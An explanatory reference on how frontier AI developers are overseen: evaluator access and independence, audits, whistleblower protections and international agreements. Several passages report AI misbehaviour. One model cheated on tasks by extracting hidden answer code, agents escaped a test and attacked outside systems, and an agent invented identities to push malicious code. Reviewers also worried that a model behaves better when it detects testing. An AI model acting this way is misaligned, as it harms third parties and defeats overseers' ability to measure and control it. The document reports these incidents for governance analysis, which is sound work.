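The EU and South Korea have both legislated for foreign companies without waiting for a treaty. South Korea has a smaller economy than Britain and still requires large foreign developers to appoint a representative. It has not yet tested this requirement against a company that refuses to comply, so its example is inconclusive. Google DeepMind, an important developer, has its headquarters in London, so a British law could require it to report incidents and let inspectors see its internal tests, whatever other countries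 decide.

Waiting also gives other governments a say in when Britain acts. At a United Nations meeting in September, President Trump said he would resist attempts to rein in AI. Hours later, at the same meeting, Burnham offered Britain as an "honest broker" for global AI principles (Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*).

The government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require serious attacks on essential services such as health, energy and water to be reported within 24 hours, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). A hospital attacked by an AI agent might therefore have to alert the authorities, but the developer testing the agent might not have to. Ministers could add requirements under the bill, but Burnham accepts that it does not fully deal with AI. He has acknowledged that governments may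 need to start introducing safeguards before the 2027 summit, though his own government has set no date for an AI bill.

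## How independent are the outside evaluators and auditors?

Outside evaluators reach their own conclusions, but the developer usually decides which models and documents they see, how long they have and what they may publish. METR takes no money from AI companies, and Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the government, yet both need a developer's permission to test an unreleased model. Outside evaluators have mostly tested what models can do, and have done far less to check whether a company followed its own safety framework.

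### From the contract to the published report

An evaluation normally starts with a nondisclosure agreement. The developer gives the evaluator access to a model and some internal information, the evaluator runs tests and writes up the results, and the developer reads the draft before publication. For the evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol that METR (2026) published on 26 June, OpenAI supplied both the final version of the model and a "railfree" version without the usual guardrails, along with access to the model's unedited reasoning. OpenAI also updated its answers to a METR questionnaire about risk.

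METR tried to estimate Sol's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated too often for this to work. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and METR trusted neither figure. METR still concluded that Sol fell short of OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, based partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI provided.

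METR needed approval from OpenAI's legal and communications staff to publish its evaluation. Both sides understood informally that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

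METR's pre-release evaluation also gave it no way to look for incidents OpenAI had missed, a limit that became clear only later. METR could assess the incidents OpenAI sent it, and found it reassuring that OpenAI monitored its internal use of models extensively and shared the incidents it found. The next day, OpenAI's on-call staff let the cybersecurity evaluation behind the Hugging Face attack continue, though OpenAI was not running its reasoning monitors on it.

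A developer can also limit what an outside reviewer examines. In 2025 OpenAI was preparing to release gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download. It asked METR to review its experiments on whether an attacker could retrain the model for biological, chemical or cyber attacks. OpenAI would consider only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days, and the review did not cover whether releasing the weights was wise. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI adopted nine.

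One of METR's most urgent requests was that OpenAI provide clear criteria for rating a model's capability "High". OpenAI replied that it had internal thresholds for biological and chemical risks, but it did not share them. METR's account of this response originally compared the published paper with an earlier draft, but OpenAI had METR remove the comparison because the draft was confidential. METR's overall conclusions did not change, but readers lost some evidence about the standard OpenAI was applying.

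METR can avoid such terms only when it doesn't need the company's help. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on model evaluations since 2023, 12 of them in partnership with developers. The other three covered models with public weights from two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Alibaba (which makes Qwen).

### AISI's tests and the model it did not get

AISI has sometimes had deeper access. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in 2025 it had given government researchers its systems at several stages of development, along with non-public configurations and internal security information. The researchers tried to get around early versions of its safeguards, and Anthropic changed its defences in response.

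AISI measures hacking ability with cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model must attack in many steps. In May 2026 it reported on a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic considered too powerful for general release. The new version completed one range in six of ten attempts and a second, which no model had completed before, in three of ten (Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The report came a month after the initial launch, so a tester who had received only the earlier version would have underestimated the hacking ability Anthropic's model already had.

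Results also go out of date quickly. AISI estimated in November 2025 that models' hacking abilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend, The Decoder reported.

In September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without letting AISI test it first. People familiar with the decision told the Financial Times that it had caused concern in the British government. Ticong found no public explanation for the decision. Anthropic limited Mythos 5.1 to selected US organisations, but it had restricted Mythos 5 in the same way and still let AISI test it. An accident during AISI's testing of Mythos 5 may have contributed to the decision, since Anthropic paused some external cybersecurity evaluations afterwards.

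AISI could still use Claude Fable 5.1, the generally available version of the same underlying model. But Fable blocks some of the sensitive work that Mythos allows, so testing it would reveal less about what the model can do. AISI had no legal power to demand fuller access, and its US counterpart, CAISI, has none either.

### Reviewing a company's own risk assessment

METR has also begun to review companies' own risk reports. In February 2026 Anthropic reported a very low risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or any of its less capable models, would cause a catastrophe by automating research. Its main evidence was a survey of 16 employees on whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

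METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found serious problems with Anthropic's survey of 16 employees about whether the model met the threshold. The lowest probability that employees could choose was "unlikely", defined as anything below 50%. Five employees first gave a higher answer, and Anthropic contacted them for clarification. Anthropic then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR learned this only from its private correspondence with Anthropic.

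METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but mainly because of outside evidence, including its own tests and months of public use in which no one credibly reported Opus 4.6 automating dangerous research. In the summary of its original review, METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied on the report alone. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of this criticism but did not, and it removed nothing from the review.

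METR had the same mixed response to an earlier Anthropic report, on the risk that Opus 4.6 would sabotage the company's work or help cause a catastrophe in some other way. METR (2026) agreed that this risk was very low but not negligible. Its main objection was that the model might detect when Anthropic was testing it and behave better during those tests. METR had also seen minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's tests had missed, and suspected there was more.

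### Testing a model and auditing a company

A reviewer who reads a risk report can find weak arguments, but may not learn whether the company's controls work as described. An audit goes further and checks the company's conduct against its framework, the law or another standard. The July attack shows why the difference matters:

| | Testing a model | Reviewing a risk report | Auditing a company |
|---|---|---|---|
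| Question | What can the model do, and how does it behave? | Does the evidence support the company's conclusion? | Did the company do what it promised or the law required? |
| Main evidence | Access to the model | The full report, supporting data and answers from staff | Internal records, system logs and staff interviews |
| What it might have found before the attack | Sol cheats on difficult tasks | OpenAI's account of its monitoring has gaps | Nobody is running the monitors on cybersecurity evaluations |

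In 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that outside checks covered developers' governance or their compliance with their own safety frameworks. Developers obtained standard information security certificates, but these don't show whether safety advisers saw the right test results before a launch.

METR has since moved closer to auditing by testing companies' controls. According to METR, one of its staff spent three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems, and reported several new vulnerabilities in March 2026. A similar test of OpenAI's monitoring found gaps in October, and OpenAI responded by extending the monitoring's coverage. These tests show whether a control can fail, but not whether executives followed the company's rules when they approved a release.

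*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed proposal for full audits. Auditors would verify a company's safety and security claims using non-public information, and judge its practices against its own policies, regulations and industry best practice. They would examine the models, the computing hardware and how the company makes decisions, because a check on one part can give a false impression of the whole. For instance, a company might control its main product well while a riskier research model, like one OpenAI had in July, runs elsewhere with fewer restrictions.

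They propose four AI Assurance Levels, which show how much confidence an audit deserves:

- Level 1 is the best of current practice. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and mainly assess particular systems. METR's October 2025 review of an earlier, pilot sabotage report from Anthropic was one of the first examples.
- Level 2 gives auditors more non-public information and a wider view of the company. The proposal treats this as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
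- Level 3 takes less of the company's account on trust and examines more of its systems and processes. It is not yet feasible.
- Level 4 would let auditors rule out significant deception by the company. It is also not yet feasible.

The levels should help readers avoid mistaking a short visit for a full inspection. They also show how modest current audits are, since even a company that reached Level 2 could mislead its auditors. Some of the paper's contributors work for METR and Apollo Research, which evaluate models and might gain work or influence from the proposal. The details therefore deserve scrutiny, though these contributors also know from experience where access falls short.

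### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Brundage and colleagues compare their plan with financial audit, in which companies show auditors confidential records and investors rely on the auditors' opinion. A well-known weakness of financial audit is that the audited company pays the auditor and usually has a say in which auditor is hired.

When AI developers choose their own auditors, audits can become less thorough over time even if the auditors are honest. Suppose a developer receives bids from two firms. One wants to interview the on-call staff and read six months of incident logs, while the other would review policy documents and a sample of test results. The second bid is cheaper, less disruptive and less likely to uncover anything embarrassing. Both firms also know that a harsh report could lose them next year's contract.

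US law reduces this problem in finance but doesn't remove it. The audit committee of a listed company's board must appoint the auditor, so executives cannot simply choose a lenient one. In 2002, after the collapse of Enron and other accounting scandals, Congress also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect audit firms and punish those that break its rules.

Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. This body could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. They also propose disclosure of financial ties, a cooling-off period for people who move between audit firms and AI companies, and standard contract terms to stop companies shopping for a favourable auditor. No such body exists yet, although the signatories of the White House accord are due to hire auditors by 31 December.

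They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. For example, a regulator could charge every developer a fee and assign the auditors itself. An auditor would then have no client to please, though the regulator would need enough expertise to choose well.

Anthropic already has a partial alternative in its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a say in choosing outside reviewers. The blogger Zvi (2026) writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not requested a review of the August 2026 risk report when it came out. METR published reviews of two sections of that report in October and November.

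### Have outside findings changed a release?

Companies have changed tests, safeguards and documents in response to outside findings, but none of the evaluations described here is publicly known to have delayed or stopped a release. AISI's work on Anthropic's safeguards had the clearest influence on a product. Anthropic has said the findings informed its changes, but outsiders cannot tell how much safer those changes made the model.

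For gpt-oss, METR's advice improved the evidence available to OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which received the recommendations directly. OpenAI corrected a flawed biology test that had overestimated performance and reran it on all the models. It also retrained gpt-oss on data closer to that test to see how capable an attacker could make the model. These changes could have affected the model's risk rating, but METR did not report that they did.

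The reviews of Opus 4.6 came too late to affect its launch, because the model had been public for weeks before METR published the first one. They did improve Anthropic's reports. METR dropped two significant criticisms and six minor ones after Anthropic revised the text, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). METR's confidence that the risk was low relied partly on evidence that a company does not have when deciding whether to launch a model. METR said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use without major incidents.

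METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low and that Sol was below the Critical threshold, so the lack of a blocked release does not prove that companies ignore evaluators. But if METR had concluded a week before launch that Sol was too dangerous to release, the terms OpenAI set would have let the company release it anyway and block METR from publishing any part of that conclusion that relied on confidential information.

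### Security, secrets and speed

Companies have a serious security argument for limiting access. An unreleased model with its safeguards switched off is dangerous if handled carelessly, and every outside tester is another target for thieves. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key giving access to public models and had later probed METR's systems. METR believed the attackers had not reached any sensitive information.

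Outside testers can also let an agent escape. All four of Anthropic's known incidents occurred in evaluations built by the same outside partner, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Anthropic now requires partners to meet certain conditions before running unreleased models without safeguards.

These incidents justify strict conditions for outsiders but not their exclusion, because OpenAI's agents escaped from an environment that OpenAI itself ran. Auditors can also learn a lot without taking away a copy of a model. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a few members of an audit team could inspect the most sensitive material at the company's offices. AI tools could summarise anything too secret for even those members to see. An auditor checking whether staff had escalated the June alarm would need to read the logs and talk to the responders,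 but wouldn't need a copy of the prototype.

The argument from trade secrets is fair to a point, and METR accepts that companies should be able to check a draft for confidential details. Anthropic let METR read all five passages it had removed from the public sabotage report. METR judged that publishing them would harm Anthropic somewhat and add little to the public's understanding of the risk, although it thought some of the information in one passage could be released. This seems a good compromise because the public learned that an independent reviewer had checked the removed passages.

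A company can protect its secrets without a veto over the whole review. Anthropic had that veto because the arrangement was still a pilot, and METR wants future agreements to let companies redact material but not block a review. Anthropic did let METR disclose whether the review contained redactions and say publicly throughout that the review was under way. If Anthropic had then blocked it, the company would at least have had to explain why.

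It is harder to make reviews both thorough and fast. METR began its formal review of Anthropic's research-automation report on 6 March, sent a draft on 14 April and published on 8 May. A developer that waited two months for every such review would lose ground to competitors. Brundage and colleagues propose spreading the work out. Auditors would examine governance and safety culture periodically, do extra reviews after a major release or serious incident, and use automated tools to watch for changes in between. Most of the work would then be finished well before a launch.

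The Decoder reported that after the Hugging Face attack, METR argued that investigators should be able to run every model involved, see complete transcripts and interview staff. For the August investigation, OpenAI chose the period that Wijk and colleagues could examine.

### To whom the evaluators answer

METR answers mainly to its donors and to readers who can criticise its work. It refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies, publishes a conflict-of-interest policy and promises to disclose any conflict it cannot remove. In August 2026 it announced about $71 million in funding commitments raised over six months. This funding gives it considerable freedom from the companies, but it still uses a lot of free access to their models and needs their cooperation for most of its important work.

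METR also has ties to the authorities. It receives some of its funding from AISI and earns a small part of its income by advising the EU's AI Office on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI. It therefore helps a regulator prepare to supervise the same companies that decide whether to invite it back. Its advice spreads its expertise, but a company might share less with METR if it feared that the advice would lead to an investigation.

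No regulator licenses METR or could bar it from the field for a careless evaluation. Its reputation would suffer and donors might leave, but only if somebody discovered the mistake, which outsiders would struggle to do when the evidence is confidential.

AISI answers to ministers, and through them to Parliament. In 2026, an agent it was testing proposed malicious code to a real open-source project and invented identities to persuade the maintainer to accept it. A human rejected the code. AISI ended all its evaluation runs and isolated the relevant machines within an hour of the alert. It then reviewed 122 runs and found 19 unauthorised actions in ten of them. Ticong reported that 17 of the 19 involved Mythos 5, and that AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cybersecurity safeguards.

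AISI published an account of the incident, so the public and Parliament can question its precautions. A private evaluator might have to tell only its client about such an incident. Neither SB 53 nor Article 55 of the EU AI Act would require the evaluator to report it to a government, because both put that duty on developers.

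## Can safety staff report concerns outside the company?

Safety staff can report some dangers and violations of the law to governments, and California and the European Union protect many of these employees from retaliation. California's protection does not cover employees who go to a journalist or a private evaluator such as METR.

These protections matter most when a company has no duty to disclose a problem. SB 53 probably did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack, let alone the message board its staff noticed in May. If a company doesn't report such a problem, the employees who saw it may be the only people who can alert a regulator. The California Senate Judiciary Committee gave a similar reason for protecting employees in its analysis of an early version of SB 53. The committee argued that the state depends on warnings from the experts who work on the models, because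 the models are opaque and few rules cover their development.

### The 2024 dispute

In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong agreement not to disparage the company. He risked losing nearly $2 million in equity he had already earned. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, but the law had offered him little protection, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*.

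In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which VentureBeat reprinted in *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety, call for right to warn*. They complained that ordinary whistleblower laws cover illegal conduct, while many of the risks they feared came from conduct that was still legal. They asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. They also wanted protection for people who went public after other routes had failed.

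SB 53 met some of these demands. It bars developers from using a contract or policy to stop covered employees from taking serious concerns to the authorities. But it does not protect employees who take concerns to an independent organisation or the public, and it does not ban non-disparagement agreements altogether.

### Whom California protects

SB 53 gives its strongest protection to "covered employees", the staff who deal with the risk of critical safety incidents. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research organisation LawAI, found it unclear who the term covers. A court could read it to include most people who work on information security, or only specialists in catastrophic risk.

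SB 53 protects covered employees who warn of a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken the law. Other employees can rely on an older California law that protects reports of legal violations, which now include breaches of SB 53. In both cases, the employee needs only reasonable cause to believe the report is true.

| Who receives the report | Covered employee warning of a catastrophic risk | Any employee reporting a breach of the law |
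|---|---|---|
| A manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate | Protected | Protected |
| California's Attorney General | Protected | Protected |
| A federal authority | Protected, but the term may not include members of Congress | Protected |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Not protected by SB 53 | Protected |
| A private evaluator, a journalist or the public | Not protected | Not protected |

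The right to report a breach may be more useful in practice than the right to report a danger. An employee who thinks the company misled the public about a dangerous test, or ignored its own safety framework, can report that without estimating how many people might die. A warning about a danger that breaks no law must meet SB 53's threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. LawAI objected that a risk of 49 deaths would apparently not qualify, whereas New York's whistleblower law can cover significant harm to one person.

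SB 53's whistleblower protections largely exclude contractors, whom companies often hire to test models, and the staff of outside evaluators. Early drafts of the bill covered contractors, but late amendments narrowed the protection, as the San Francisco Public Press reported in *California's new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections*.

Large developers must also give covered employees a way to report concerns anonymously inside the company. The law, as published by FindLaw, requires the company to update the employee who made the report every month on its investigation. The company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, leaving out any officer or director accused in the report.

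This could get a warning to directors when management would not otherwise have told them. But they might not hear it for up to a quarter, which is a long time in AI development. If someone at OpenAI had used the channel in late May to report the agents' message board, the company could lawfully have waited until after the July attack to tell the directors. LawAI also pointed out that companies could often work out who had sent an anonymous report, and that SB 53 does not expressly forbid them from trying.

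An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. The employee must first show that a protected report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by the higher standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same anyway for legitimate reasons. A judge can grant temporary relief before the case ends, and must consider whether the punishment would frighten colleagues into silence. These rules give the employee more leverage than the state's fine for retaliation of at most $10,000 per violation.

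A protected report may still achieve little. LawAI found that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to act on a danger if the company has not broken the law. Covered employees' reports are also exempt from public records requests, so the public may never learn of them.

Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, is suing the company for retaliation and wrongful discharge. He alleges that a co-founder fired him in September 2025, just before he was to give xAI's leaders a presentation on AI safety. SB 53 was not yet in force, and the older law protects warnings about illegality but not about danger alone. Kim also alleges that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed" that it would commit unlawful acts, wording that may help him under the older law (Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026)). xAI did not immediately comment on the suit.

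### OpenAI's dismissals and the problem of leaks

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three researchers, whom the press identified as Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI accused them of mishandling sensitive information "outside established company procedures", in a statement quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026).

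The researchers disputed this. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property. Wang wrote that OpenAI fired her for opening an executive's email. She said she had once needed access to it for her work, and the IT department had failed to remove that access.

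OpenAI told NPR that all three fired employees had broken its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (NPR, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). A research leader wrote in an internal memo that the company does not fire people for raising concerns.

California law probably does not protect what the researchers dismissed by OpenAI allegedly told outsiders. Charlie Bullock, a policy director at LawAI, noted that the law covers reports to the government or within the company, but not to private groups or the press. He thought the law probably should not cover reports to outside safety groups, though he did not judge whether the dismissals were justified (Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*). The researchers might still have a claim if they could show that a protected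 warning they gave inside OpenAI contributed to their dismissal.

OpenAI has a legitimate reason to control such conversations. Nolan relayed a Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, which could help an attacker. A company also cannot easily give staff access to unreleased models if each employee may decide alone what to tell outsiders. But according to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it (ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026)).

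Outsiders cannot tell who is right because the evidence that would settle the matter is confidential. OpenAI could reduce suspicion by giving each dismissed researcher a written explanation, which need not make any secrets public. It could also agree in advance with evaluators on what staff may tell them. Without such rules, employees assigned to help an investigation may withhold useful information because they fear for their jobs. The three researchers warned that their dismissals were already having this effect on colleagues. Later in October, 20 House Democrats asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to protect whistleblowers (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*).

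### What the companies promise

Company policies can go further than the law. The 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy let staff report breaches of the policy anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer. In it, Anthropic also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns publicly. That promise covers public disclosures, which SB 53 does not protect, but Anthropic can rewrite its policy.

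OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in 2024, after the dispute over its exit agreements. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index found that OpenAI was the only one of seven developers to have published its full whistleblowing policy. SB 53 has since required developers to tell covered employees about their rights, but not to publish their internal policies, so outsiders still cannot always compare those policies.

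A published policy is also a poor guide to how safe employees feel. In September 2026 Korbak wrote on X that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, and very happy that he was allowed to say so. OpenAI dismissed him within about three weeks. It denies that his outspokenness was the reason, but colleagues deciding whether to speak up have only that denial to rely on.

### The proposed federal law

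No US federal law specifically protects AI whistleblowers. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act with bipartisan support in May 2025. It was still in committee in June 2026, when Legisletter's *S. 1792* summarised it. Under the bill, workers could take a warning to Congress, the Justice Department or their own managers. If the company retaliated, they could win back their jobs and receive double their lost pay.

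The bill would protect warnings of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, without SB 53's threshold of 50 casualties. It would also stop companies from using employment contracts to force these disputes into private arbitration. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill and extended it to contractors. Sayidali and colleagues consider this the strongest proposal before Congress but want it to go further. One of them, Karl Koch, founded the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which campaigns on the issue.

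The bill would not clearly have protected the three OpenAI researchers either, because METR is not a government body. A draft of the SAFE AI Act might help more. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). An employee who told one of these evaluators about a catastrophic risk could argue that SB 53 protected the conversation as a report to a federal authority. The same conversation with a private evaluator would not have that protection.

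### The European channel

People with a professional connection to a model's provider, including employees, contractors and suppliers, can use an online tool to report suspected breaches of the AI Act anonymously to the EU's AI Office. They can write in any EU language, attach documents and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox (European Commission, *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). The AI Office should confirm receipt within seven working days and normally report on its follow-up within three months, or six in exceptional cases (eucrim, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*).

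Since 2 August 2026 the EU's Whistleblower Directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. It also protects some public disclosures, for example when the authorities fail to act in time or the public faces imminent danger. A company cannot invalidate a report that meets the Directive's conditions just by calling the information a trade secret. The Directive offers considerably better protection than California does.

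The strength of the Directive's protection varies by country because each member state had to write the Directive into its own law. All had done so by July 2025, but the Commission had not yet confirmed that every national law met the standard, according to the website artificialintelligenceact.eu. It is also unclear how far the Act covers models still being tested, so an employee who reports a dangerous prototype may not know whether the company has broken the Act. Reasonable grounds for thinking so should be enough for the employee to be protected.

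### An engineer in London

Suppose an engineer in London works for a US developer under an English employment contract. She believes the company left an alarming hacking result out of its public report on a new model. She should first check whether the report mentions a redaction, which SB 53 may allow. If it mentions none, and the omission made the report misleading about a catastrophic risk, the company may have broken California law.

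The main protection for safety staff in Britain is the Employment Rights Act 1996. It covers workers who reasonably believe that their report is in the public interest and tends to show a danger to health or safety or a breach of a legal obligation. The obligation can arise under foreign law, so a suspected breach of California's SB 53 could count. A confidentiality clause cannot prevent a report that the Act protects.

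British whistleblowing law most readily protects a safety employee who reports a concern to her employer. She could also report to an official body on a government list, but each body covers only particular matters, and Britain has no regulator for frontier AI. The law protects reports to journalists and other outsiders only under stricter conditions. For instance, she might have to show that she had already raised the matter internally or reasonably feared retaliation, and that going outside the company was reasonable.

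She can also write to California's Attorney General, who can act on a misleading report. But LawAI says California's whistleblower law covers only employees whose contracts fall under California law, so it would probably not protect her job. If the company offers the model in the EU, she can also use the AI Office's tool. The Office would keep her identity confidential, but according to AIWI, Koch's organisation, the Directive protects her from retaliation only if her contract is under EU law. A British tribunal would probably judge either report under the stricter conditions for telling outsiders.

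If the omission also misled investors, she could contact the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Koch has noted that US regulators accept tips from overseas but have limited power to protect the people who send them (Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool*).

No international body is known to take reports from AI developers' staff and protect them from retaliation. British law also protects disclosures made to get legal advice, so the engineer's safest course is probably to get that advice and raise the omission internally in writing. If the company does nothing, she can more easily justify reporting the omission to authorities in California or Brussels.

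## Does any international agreement bind the developers?

No international agreement in force binds AI developers, and no international body can demand a document from one of their safety teams. The closest is a Council of Europe treaty that has not taken effect and would bind governments, not developers. The EU AI Act binds developers across 27 countries, but EU institutions made and enforce it, and countries outside the EU have no say in it.

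| Agreement or body | Status in December 2026 | Could it demand a document from a safety team? |
|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention on AI | Not in force | No, though a national body overseeing it might |
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | Voluntary | No |
| Hiroshima code and OECD reporting | Voluntary | No, companies choose whether to report |
| Dumfries House Principles | Voluntary | No |
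| Network of government AI institutes | Technical cooperation | No, though the EU's AI Office can under EU law |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | Advisory | No |
| US-China dialogue | Announced, with few public terms | No known power to do so |
| Manchester Compact | A British proposal for November 2027 | Not as Britain has described it so far |

### A treaty with one ratification

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the European Union. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. Eleven non-member states, including the United States, Japan and Israel, took part in the negotiations, but China did not.

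In late October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Canada and the EU. A Council of Europe leaflet counts every G7 member as a signatory, but France, Germany and Italy have not signed separately, so that count relies on the EU's signature.

A signatory must ratify the treaty before it is bound. Only the EU has done so, on 15 May 2026, as the Council of Europe (2026) announced. The treaty needs five ratifications, including at least three from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU counts towards the five but not the three, because it is not a member state. After the fifth ratification, three months must pass, and the treaty then takes effect on the first day of the next month. Even if four more countries had ratified it in early December 2026, it would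 not have taken effect until April 2027.

The treaty would also give governments wide discretion over how they deal with private companies. Under Article 3 of the text published by the Council of Europe (2024), each government that joins must apply the treaty to its public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, it can either apply the treaty's principles and obligations or take "other appropriate measures" to deal with the risks. It must declare which it has chosen, and can change its declaration at any time.

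Those other measures can be weak. According to the treaty's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), they may be administrative or voluntary, and a government does not necessarily have to pass new laws. The report is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty, but a government that wanted to do little could cite it. If the United States ratified the convention, it might offer the White House accord as its appropriate measure, which would leave OpenAI with the same commitments as before.

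Norway has declared that it will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to private companies. The EU has declared that it will do so through the AI Act, which already covers developers that sell there. Ukraine has chosen "other appropriate measures" instead. Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, traces the treaty's approach to public and private users of AI to its origins in the Council of Europe. The Council's human rights treaties are mainly about what states do, and the convention is easier to understand as an extension of that tradition than as a law for AI companies.

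### What the convention leaves out

A government does not have to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests. According to the explanatory report, this exemption applies no matter who carries out the activities, so it could cover a company that builds a hacking model for an intelligence agency. The convention does not cover national defence at all. It does cover a commercial model that also has security uses, to the extent that the developer intends the model for other purposes.

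These exemptions probably made the treaty possible, since few governments would let foreign officials discuss their intelligence work. But they exclude some of the systems other countries have most reason to worry about. The government that benefits from a secret system also decides, at least at first, whether the exemption applies.

The convention handles unreleased models better than the EU AI Act does. It exempts research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. OpenAI's agents were taking a test when they broke out in July 2026, and California alleges that agents also attacked foreign databases of health information. A test that can expose patients' records could well interfere with their right to privacy. Under this wording, a government could not dismiss the attack merely because OpenAI had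 never released the prototype.

The duty would still fall on the government. If the convention had been in force in July with the United States as a party, American officials would have had to exchange relevant information about such risks with the other parties "as appropriate". That duty expressly includes risks that arise in research and in the private sector. But officials could not have reported OpenAI's role before 20 July, because nobody outside the company knew until then that its agents were responsible.

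### Why its follow-up stops at governments

The treaty's main forum is a Conference of the Parties, where government representatives meet on no fixed timetable. Each government must report to the conference within two years of joining, and periodically after that, on what it has done about public authorities and private companies. The conference can discuss problems and recommend how to interpret the treaty, but its recommendations are not legally binding.

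Governments that disagree over the convention must settle the dispute by negotiation or other peaceful means. The convention creates no court and sets no fines. Its conference may hold public hearings with outsiders where appropriate, so it could invite a developer's head of safety, who could decline.

The convention does best on the first of the four tests from the start of this reference because it has a standard, although the drafters deliberately kept its principles general. Article 9, for instance, requires measures to ensure accountability for harm to human rights, but doesn't specify how dangerous a model must be before a company should hold it back. On the other three tests, the convention provides rather mild accountability between states. A government discloses its own actions, other governments judge them, and failure leads to a recommendation.

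Article 26 could have more effect because it requires each party to have at least one independent body to oversee compliance, with the "necessary powers, expertise and resources". If a country gave that body the right to inspect developers, it could demand a safety team's test results under national law. A party may assign the job to an existing regulator, such as a data protection authority. Whether the treaty affects safety teams therefore depends mostly on each country's own legislation.

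Strengthening the treaty later would be slow. An amendment takes effect only after every party accepts it, so a single government could block a new duty to report dangerous test results. Willing countries could avoid this by agreeing to a separate protocol, which would bind only those that joined.

### Twenty companies and the Seoul promises

The voluntary agreements are more specific about safety teams than the treaty is. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, and four joined later. The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, as well as the Chinese developers Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI, but not DeepSeek.

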